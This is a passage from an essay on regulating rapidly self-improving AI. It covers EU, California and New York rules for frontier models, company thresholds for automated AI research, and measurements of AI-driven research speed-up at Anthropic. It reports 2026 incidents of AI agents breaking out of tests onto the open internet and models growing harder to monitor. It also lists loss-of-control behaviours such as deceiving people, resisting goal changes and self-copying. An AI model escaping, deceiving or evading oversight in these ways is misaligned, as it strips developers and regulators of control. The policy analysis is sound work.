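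He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the second condition. Much of the world already runs on software owned by companies that build or finance frontier AI, so a new model can reach billions of people in an update. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that having access to a model is different from using it. They report that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on a given day. Both sides are right, but about different effects of AI. People have to change their habits before they get useful work from a new model, but a fault in an update reaches everyone who installs it.

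Lazar cites the history of biased algorithms as evidence that anticipation works. Researchers warned early that software trained on past decisions would discriminate, and he argues that the damage has been smaller than their papers suggested because people acted on the warnings. This is plausible, but as hard to prove as the value of the Y2K software repairs.

Lazar limits anticipation to what he calls the technological horizon, the range of possible futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about present AI and institutions. Within that range, he asks which features of a system would make particular outcomes more likely, rather than what will happen. For example, agents that can use a computer might stop improving for years, match a competent office worker or surpass everyone. An ethicist can study the effects of each outcome without predicting which will happen.

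Lazar then asks whether truly transformative AI lies inside the horizon or beyond it. Most of what MacAskill and Moorhouse describe seems to lie beyond it, because an intelligence explosion would change both the technology and the institutions that Lazar holds roughly fixed. They nearly say so when they observe that someone in 1925 who tried hard to predict the next century would have missed many of its main problems. The beginning of an explosion is different because existing companies, under existing laws, would be using recognisable descendants of today's models to do research. A legislature can plan for that stage in detail, but for later stages it can do little more than make sure that competent people have the power to act.

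Narayanan and Kapoor set a similar limit on their own forecast. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about factories but would have wasted time trying to predict electricity. They expect to be able to foresee later stages as those get closer. If change is fast enough, the next stage may arrive soon after it becomes foreseeable.

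### Signs of a break

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and earlier computing, and proposes five tests for telling continuity from a singularity. Makrehchi, an engineer at Ontario Tech University, expects most uses of AI to be governable in familiar ways but thinks the extreme ones could be catastrophic.

He also says that history contains no true singularities, because societies eventually absorbed every earlier shock. His examples weaken the claim. He says that evolving states and markets absorbed the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between continents after 1492, but the Aztec and Inca states collapsed and most of the people of the Americas died. A regulator should ask who could adapt to a shock from AI and who would be overwhelmed by it.

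The first test is whether simple trends still predict how well new models perform. A regulator could run this test with data from developers, but the result would not distinguish between the two programmes. MacAskill and Moorhouse base their case for an intelligence explosion on trends that continue smoothly, so those trends could keep predicting performance every year until AI systems outnumbered human researchers. The test would detect the kind of break that Vinge expected, but not the kind that Kurzweil expected.

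Another test is whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress. This is the easiest to check from outside, because data centres need planning permission and an electricity supply. But it would miss an intelligence explosion driven by better software, in which a company gets much more from the same machines without using more electricity.

Makrehchi also asks whether audits and incident reports still reduce harm, and whether schools, courts and labour markets adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. An official could follow both, given good records. But Narayanan and Kapoor note that the main public database of AI incidents relies on news reports, so a rise in recorded harm may only reflect greater interest from journalists. Adaptation is even harder to judge. Makrehchi calls AI the fastest-spreading technology in history because it reached hundreds of millions of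 users in a year or two, but Narayanan and Kapoor look at hours of use and do not find record speed. With either test, an official would learn the result only after the damage had begun.

The remaining test is whether AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight. It comes closest to Good's process, and it is the only one of the five that could give warning of an explosion in software. However, a few companies would hold the evidence. A company could also easily get around the test by having an employee approve every change, since it could then truthfully say that people remained in charge even if the employee no longer understood the changes. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest instead marking the start of an intelligence explosion at the point where AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. They want people to agree on this threshold in advance,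 since each small advance may look too modest to cause alarm. An official would need access to the companies' records to use either test, and would also need a way of deciding what counts as half of a researcher's work to use the second.

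## Laws for frontier models in Europe and the American states

The legislators who wrote the first laws for frontier models chose to measure the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, which is much easier to check than how much research AI systems do. None of these laws mentions a singularity, but all of them set duties for models that did not exist when legislators wrote them.

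### How the EU classifies a model

Kaminski and Selbst (2026) trace the EU AI Act's structure to Europe's product safety rules, but add that legislators drafted the provisions on general-purpose AI later and departed from that structure. Product safety law suits a lift or a toy, because an inspector knows how people will use it. For general-purpose models, the legislators instead tied the strictest duties to what a model can do and how widely its effects can spread.

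A provider, the company that puts a model on the market, first works out whether the model is general-purpose. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only forecasts the weather falls outside the rules, however much computing its training took.

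Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The statutory definition, reproduced in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, covers capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so EU legislators did not have to define superintelligence.

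Because capabilities are hard to measure, the legislators chose to presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, unless the provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and include its estimate and method (PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). The provider can argue that the model's actual capabilities do not justify the classification (Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025)), but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument (Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*).

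The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. SpringLex's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists the criteria it must consider, including the number of parameters, training data, compute, test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts.

### Working out the number

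Engineers estimate the training compute of a language model as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four.

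| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^25 (EU presumption) | Above 10^26 (California and New York) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | No | No |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 400 billion | 42 trillion | 1.0 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes, barely |

The smallest model is an example from the Commission's guidelines, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The formula gives the same answer as the Commission.

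An inspector can also check a company's figure against the hardware it used, a method the European Commission (2025) sets out in an annex to the guidelines. In another example, the Commission estimates that a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100 processors took 6.5 × 10^23 operations. That is about 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, roughly half the advertised maximum, which is plausible for a well-run training job. If a company rented far more chip-hours than its declared total required, the inspector would have reason to ask what the rest were for. A developer can also make the estimate before training starts, so the trigger can apply before the model is finished.

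The number of training operations is still a poor measure of danger. CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre, expects it to become less reliable as distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models improve. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one and gains much of its ability with far fewer operations. A model can also do better on hard problems by working on them for longer after training, and that extra computation does not count towards its training total. Conversely, a very large model may be harmless if it was trained badly.

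Better methods also make the threshold less effective. If they cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, matching the 400-billion-parameter model in the third row would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations after one year and 4 × 10^24 after two, which is below the European threshold of 10^25. The danger possible from a model trained with 10^25 operations keeps rising, while the damage a 250-gram drone can do stays roughly the same from year to year.

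The Commission can respond by changing the threshold or adding others, as its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. This is quick for legislation, and probably fast enough if methods improve at the pace in the example.

### What the provider must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and must assess and reduce the risks. Providers of these riskier models must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models against theft.

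These duties are broad, so the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice that turns them into procedures. The Commission published the Code in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show how they comply, or they can prove compliance in some other way, as Meta chose to do.

Signatories must assess four risks for every model in this class: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The experts defined loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They listed several possible causes, including a model deceiving people, resisting changes to its goals, copying itself, and autonomously creating or improving AI models. The last of these is close to the process Good described in 1965.

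Under the Code, a provider writes a safety framework with risk tiers based on what a model can do. It must also estimate when it will develop a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached, and explain its assumptions. It then tests the model, usually with help from outside evaluators, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider must reduce the risk before going ahead, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model. The provider sends the AI Office a report before release.

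The forecast is a sensible way to use expectations about rapid progress. The Commission can compare a company's timeline with what happens, whether or not it believes the timeline, and ask for an explanation if a model arrives two years early. But companies choose the tiers and judge their own results, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to set the next tier slightly above the model it wants to sell.

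### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the tools in order of severity: officials can demand documents, test a model themselves or hire someone to do it, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also fine a provider for a misleading answer to a request for information.

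So far, the Commission has mainly asked companies for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests, one to developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and one to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

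By October, the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins during tests. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission sent further questions in early November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that officials asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. They also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

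A duty to report helps only with incidents the company has noticed. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. But she also said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

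In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson for the Commission said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. In September, another spokesperson had said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

The Commission has modest capacity to use these powers. Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute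 and test results independently.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer that uses its best model to build the next one may not release that model for months, or ever. It is unclear whether the AI Act applies to such unreleased models, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) calls this a structural gap, because some of the models that escaped from tests in 2026 were unreleased. The lawyers in Constantin's article also think the research exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach.

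*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may still cover models that a company keeps to itself, and that this is especially important for recursive self-improvement. The Act's text partly supports this view. One of its recitals exempts a company's own model from these duties only when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for the company's next product is arguably essential to that product. If the model also breaks into a stranger's computer, it very likely affects that person's rights.

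Another clause exempts testing before release from the Act, unless it takes place in real-world conditions. A company could argue that it meant to test its agent in a sealed environment, and the Commission could reply that the agent ended up on the open internet. Bloomberg's sources suggest a simpler approach, with the Commission treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment. No court has yet ruled on these questions.

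Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes autonomous AI research as one of the most consequential ways a company can use an internal model. Companies' legal duties in Europe are also least certain for this use.

### California's veto and second attempt

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does at least $500 million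 in damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

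Newsom was right that size is a crude proxy, but a legislature can fix this by adding another way for a model to be covered, as the EU did when it let the Commission designate smaller models. His point about high-risk settings resembles Mueller's advice to regulate each use of AI separately, and both leave out harm done in the laboratory.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the ban on risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits. Newsom apparently accepted model size as a trigger for lighter duties. This is defensible, because if a crude threshold catches a harmless model, writing an unnecessary report is a much smaller burden than delaying a product.

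SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers and puts the heaviest duties on those whose annual revenue, including affiliates, is above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Later rounds of training count towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer can't avoid it by splitting training into stages.

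A catastrophic risk, in SB 53, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
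- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This definition is much easier to apply than one based on superintelligence, because a court can count casualties and estimate damage. The drafters also avoided the dispute about whether machines have motives. A prosecutor would have to prove that a model evaded control and helped to cause harm on the required scale, but not that it wanted to escape.

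California deals with internal use more directly than the EU does. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of using frontier models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks. The developer must also review its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law does not define that word, so a firm could let a model write code for hundreds of engineers and still argue that its use was not extensive.

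### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53. The earlier version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, instead requires developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and will deal with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

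Illinois's SB 315 explicitly includes development among the activities that bring a company under its rules. Huxiu notes that the main disclosure duties in these state measures still begin at deployment, so the measures reach training only indirectly, through assessments of internal use and annual outside audits. The audit requirement restores an important part of SB 1047. An annual audit may not catch a fast change as it happens, but it can show whether the company's earlier summaries were accurate.

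### Four requirements, applied

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models | Listed kinds of conduct and harm | Similar to California |
| Trigger | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
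| Response in time | Under the Code, tests before release and incident reports within 2 to 15 days | Report on release, incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Authority | The Commission can inspect, restrict, recall and fine | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | A supervisory office, with penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

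All three laws have workable definitions and triggers, unlike the European Parliament's proposal for electronic persons. They differ most in the authority they grant. The Commission can take a model off the European market, while California's attorney general can mainly seek a penalty that is very small for a company with $500 million in revenue. But a European recall would not switch off a copy running in an American data centre.

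All three laws are weakest in how they provide for responding to an incident. Most of the deadlines start when a developer notices an incident or decides to release a model, so they suit failures that leave time to investigate. A capable agent could do a lot of damage in the 24 hours that California allows for its most urgent reports. SB 1047's shutdown requirement was the closest any of these legislatures came to having a response in place beforehand.

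### What the drafters feared

Fear of runaway AI influenced these laws. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A group of European legislators working on the AI Act found parts of the appeal alarmist, but agreed that very powerful AI needed political attention and promised rules for it. A recital in the final Act mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. In October 2026 the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control, model monitoring and recursive self-improvement, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

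Virkkunen is more sceptical. She said that industry warnings about human extinction could be part of companies' marketing, but that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). Her regulator can enforce the Act without deciding whether the warnings are correct.

The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, co-sponsored California's SB 1047. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk promoted by a few think tanks. The bill's text, however, dealt with weapons, infrastructure and money. The findings in SB 53 mention loss of control, but also hacking and biological attacks, which worry many people who have no interest in the singularity.

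Most of these duties would make sense even to someone who rejected the singularity framework. A security official should want to know whether a model helps people make weapons, even if it never designs a successor. The provisions on loss of control and internal use owe more to fears of a singularity, but the break-ins of 2026 have also given them an ordinary justification. LeCun's criticism therefore helps explain why some people support the bill, but it is weaker as an argument against the bill itself.

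### If progress became abrupt

Suppose a developer's internal model finds a training method that needs a tenth of the usual operations. The company uses it to train a successor with 9 × 10^24 operations, which matches a model that would previously have needed 9 × 10^25. Neither the European presumption nor the American threshold would apply. The Commission could designate the successor under Annex XIII, but only if it knew the model existed. If the company then built another generation in three weeks, California's next quarterly summary might describe a model already two generations old.

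A trigger based on the share of research that AI does could cover this case, and some companies have set such thresholds for themselves. Legislators could also require developers to report any unexpectedly large gain in training efficiency, which an engineer would notice within days.

The legal definitions also assume some foresight. California's covers only foreseeable risks, while the EU's covers effects that have already occurred or are reasonably foreseeable. This is fair to companies, since it would be odd to punish them for failing to predict what nobody could. But Vinge expected the decisive step to surprise even the researchers who take it. If it does, their company could have a published framework, an up-to-date quarterly summary and a correct compute estimate, and would have broken none of these laws.

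## Automated AI research as a regulatory trigger

Good's process starts when machines take over the work of designing machines. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each specified how much of that work AI could do before they would need extra precautions. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, an American National Security Memorandum and the EU AI Act also treat AI that develops better AI as a key concern. Officials therefore have a better chance of measuring automated AI research than any other part of the singularity framework, and in 2026 several groups of researchers tried to measure it.

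### Three companies' thresholds

The table compares Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy with the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | Threshold | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Dramatic acceleration", roughly two years of past progress in one year | Explain in a published risk report how it keeps the danger low |
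| OpenAI, High | AI helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Tighten security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a "generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI makes progress much faster, for example twice the earlier rate | Tighten security and justify deployment, including large-scale internal use |
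| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Tighten security further |

A company can test whether a system could replace a research team before it relies on that system. But it can confirm that its pace has doubled only after months of faster progress, when its models have already changed. OpenAI's requirement of several months at five times the old speed would be met very late. If a new generation of models normally takes five months, OpenAI could produce three or four generations in that time.

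The companies also use different baselines for measuring progress. Anthropic uses 2018 to 2024, Google uses 2020 to 2024 and OpenAI uses 2024 alone. Progress was not steady over those years, so the same twelve months of work could count as a doubling at one company and fall short at another.

Only OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a company to stop. Anthropic used to promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. In all three cases, the company decides whether it has crossed its own threshold. A legislator could borrow the definitions, but would have to establish who has the authority to apply and enforce them.

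### A model of the loop

A simple model shows why people disagree so much about what happens once AI does the research. In this model, A = R^r, where A is the level of AI, R is all the research done so far, and r determines how much A rises as research accumulates. Doubling the research doubles A if r is 1, quadruples it if r is 2, and raises it by about 41 percent if r is 1/2.

Suppose that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to its level, so that dR/dt = A. If R starts at 1, one unit of time is how long it would take to double the total research done so far at the starting pace. If r is not 1, the solution is R = [1 − (r − 1)t]^(−1/(r − 1)).

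| r | A at t = 0.5 | A at t = 0.9 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 100 | Infinite at t = 1 |
| 1.2 | 1.88 | 3.29 | Infinite at t = 5 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | Exponential growth |
| 1/2 | 1.25 | 1.45 | The same gain in each period, so percentage growth slows |

In the model, growth becomes infinite in finite time only if r is above 1. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the model must fail before that point, but it could describe the growth leading up to it fairly well. The value of r gives a numerical answer to Chalmers's question about proportionality.

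An inspector would need very accurate early data to tell which of the middle rows of the table a company was following. At t = 0.9, AI has slightly more than tripled if r is 1.2 and slightly less than tripled if r is 1. By t = 4.5, its level is a million if r is 1.2 and 90 if r is 1.

### How large is r?

David Thorstad begins his objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis* by observing that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, each generation of AI researchers will have a harder job than the last.

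The best reply is that r already accounts for ideas becoming much harder to find. Effort on chips grew by about 7 percent a year while chip density grew by about 35 percent, so r was about 5, far above 1. Chip progress didn't explode because chips did not do the research, so companies had to hire people for it. Thorstad's evidence shows that progress needs more and more effort, but AI that does research would supply more effort as it improved.

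The same division gives an estimate for AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast algorithms improve, measured by the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given ability. The estimates for large models range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. Staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year, and the supply of chips grew about 3.3-fold. If total research effort tripled each year, r would be ln 2.5 / ln 3, or 0.83, on the lowest estimate and 2.1 on the highest. If effort only doubled, even the lowest estimate would give an r of 1.3.

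Published ranges are just as wide. In a 2025 model of a software-driven intelligence explosion, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. This evidence doesn't support a confident claim that r is above or below 1.

### Compute, experiments and people

Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is stronger. A process with several steps can go no faster than its slowest step allows. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that AI wrote code so quickly at Anthropic that human reviewers became the bottleneck. If review takes a third of the time needed to produce a piece of software, AI that does the rest instantly makes the whole job only three times faster.

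Experiments need computing power as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and unreleased models. If research speed grows only with the square root of A because the number of chips is fixed, then dR/dt = R^(r/2), and an explosion needs an r above 2. With r at 1.2, the percentage growth rate of R would fall over time.

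The gains may also come in a short burst. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each needs one unit of computing at first and AI makes one of them ten times more efficient, the total falls from 2 units to 1.1. Making it a thousand times more efficient only brings the total down to about 1. An early burst of progress therefore doesn't show that the loop will keep going. AI could also become superhuman at tasks that a computer can easily check, such as making a program run faster, without getting much better at medicine or management.

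Defenders can answer that companies can ease bottlenecks. A company short of human reviewers can have AI check routine code, and a company with better products can use the extra revenue to buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes the second effect. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

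Toby Ord thinks models of this kind make infinite growth look too easy. The equation dR/dt = A assumes that better AI starts work immediately, but a company first has to train a model, test it and put it to use. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that growth cannot become infinite unless the time from one generation of AI to the next rapidly approaches zero.

A legislature that meets twice a year would not be able to tell some kinds of finite AI growth from a singularity. Suppose every generation takes three months, and the first doubles the level of AI, the second triples it, the third quadruples it, and so on. The level is finite on every date, but it is 120 times higher after one year and 362,880 times higher after two.

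Thorstad also argues that the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim and so needs extraordinary evidence. A regulator does not have to settle this, as with claims of inevitability, and can act on ordinary evidence that one company's models are improving twice as fast as they used to. Even if the speedup ended after two years, it could overwhelm rules written for the old pace.

### Chess ratings

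In a series of 2018 essays, Ed Felten, who had helped lead the White House work on AI, used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion. For decades, the computing power and the quality of the algorithms available to chess programs grew exponentially, but the programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose roughly in a straight line. Their progress did not accelerate when they overtook the best human players. Felten concluded that AI may need exponentially growing inputs just to improve at a steady rate. Thorstad makes a similar argument about several fields.

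However, a straight line on the Elo scale is an exponential curve when skill is measured by the ratio of the players' expected scores. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much, and a player rated 800 points above is expected to score a hundred times as much. Felten's steady progress could therefore equally be described as exponential, and neither scale measures how useful the extra skill is.

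A chess program also does nothing but play chess. It doesn't design its successor, so its record can't show what happens when a system does. Felten's example is good evidence that nothing special happens merely because a machine passes the human level, contrary to some popular accounts of the singularity.

Cunningham and colleagues address the problem of scales by estimating how much each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into a single score, raises research productivity. They calculate that a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the company adds no people or chips, requires each point to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the researchers estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared.

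The loop would then be about three-fifths as strong as it needs to be. The authors call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it assumes engineers judge their own productivity correctly. They also think the return has been rising. Politicians who want to know whether an explosion has begun would learn more from this figure, updated every few months, than from surveys of when experts expect AGI.

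### The speed-up at Anthropic

Most of the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from Anthropic. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cited a test in which AI has to reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later. The paper also cited METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, at 16 hours or more, close to the longest METR could measure.

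Neither result shows how much faster a company is progressing. A model may complete a well-defined two-day task and still be poor at deciding which task is worth doing. METR tested AI on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made 82 improvements, which together made training 33 times faster. The most active contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models the optimised program and a budget of up to $10,000. According to The Decoder, the models made only small contributions.

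Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to an apple-picking robot. The robot quickly picks the apples it can reach, and people have to pick the rest. A company that brings in a better agent might mistake a surge of easy gains for permanently faster progress.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which found that its AI model, Claude, was leading about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from almost none in February. Claude leads a task when it carries out the whole task from a simple instruction while people supervise. According to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*, Claude itself rated the work on a scale developed by an outside AI company, and people checked the results. Anthropic found no case in which Claude worked without any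 human involvement.

The index measures who does the work, and an official could request it monthly. But the share depends on how the company divides its work into tasks. If an engineer splits one job into ten small ones and gives nine to Claude, the share rises even though nothing else has changed. The index also doesn't show whether the company is getting faster. When Anthropic checked its pace in September, it found no sustained twofold speed-up.

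METR reached a higher estimate two months later. Anthropic gave METR's staff access to internal data, and they worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and received no payment except free use of Anthropic's models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also drew on Anthropic's training compute data and on test results for unreleased models.

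METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio was 1.4.

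It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI contributed 80 percent of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

The staff's own estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. The two figures are closer than they look, though, because if AI makes half of a company's work 12 times faster and doesn't change the other half, the company speeds up by about 1.85 times.

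METR's estimate could be too high, because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It could also be too low for the next year if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

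Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the findings meant that Anthropic had probably crossed its own "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and adds that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation is naive because Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mainly assists them, and a company can double its pace with such help without a self-sustaining loop. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues fits METR's finding, since Anthropic was still adding chips and people.

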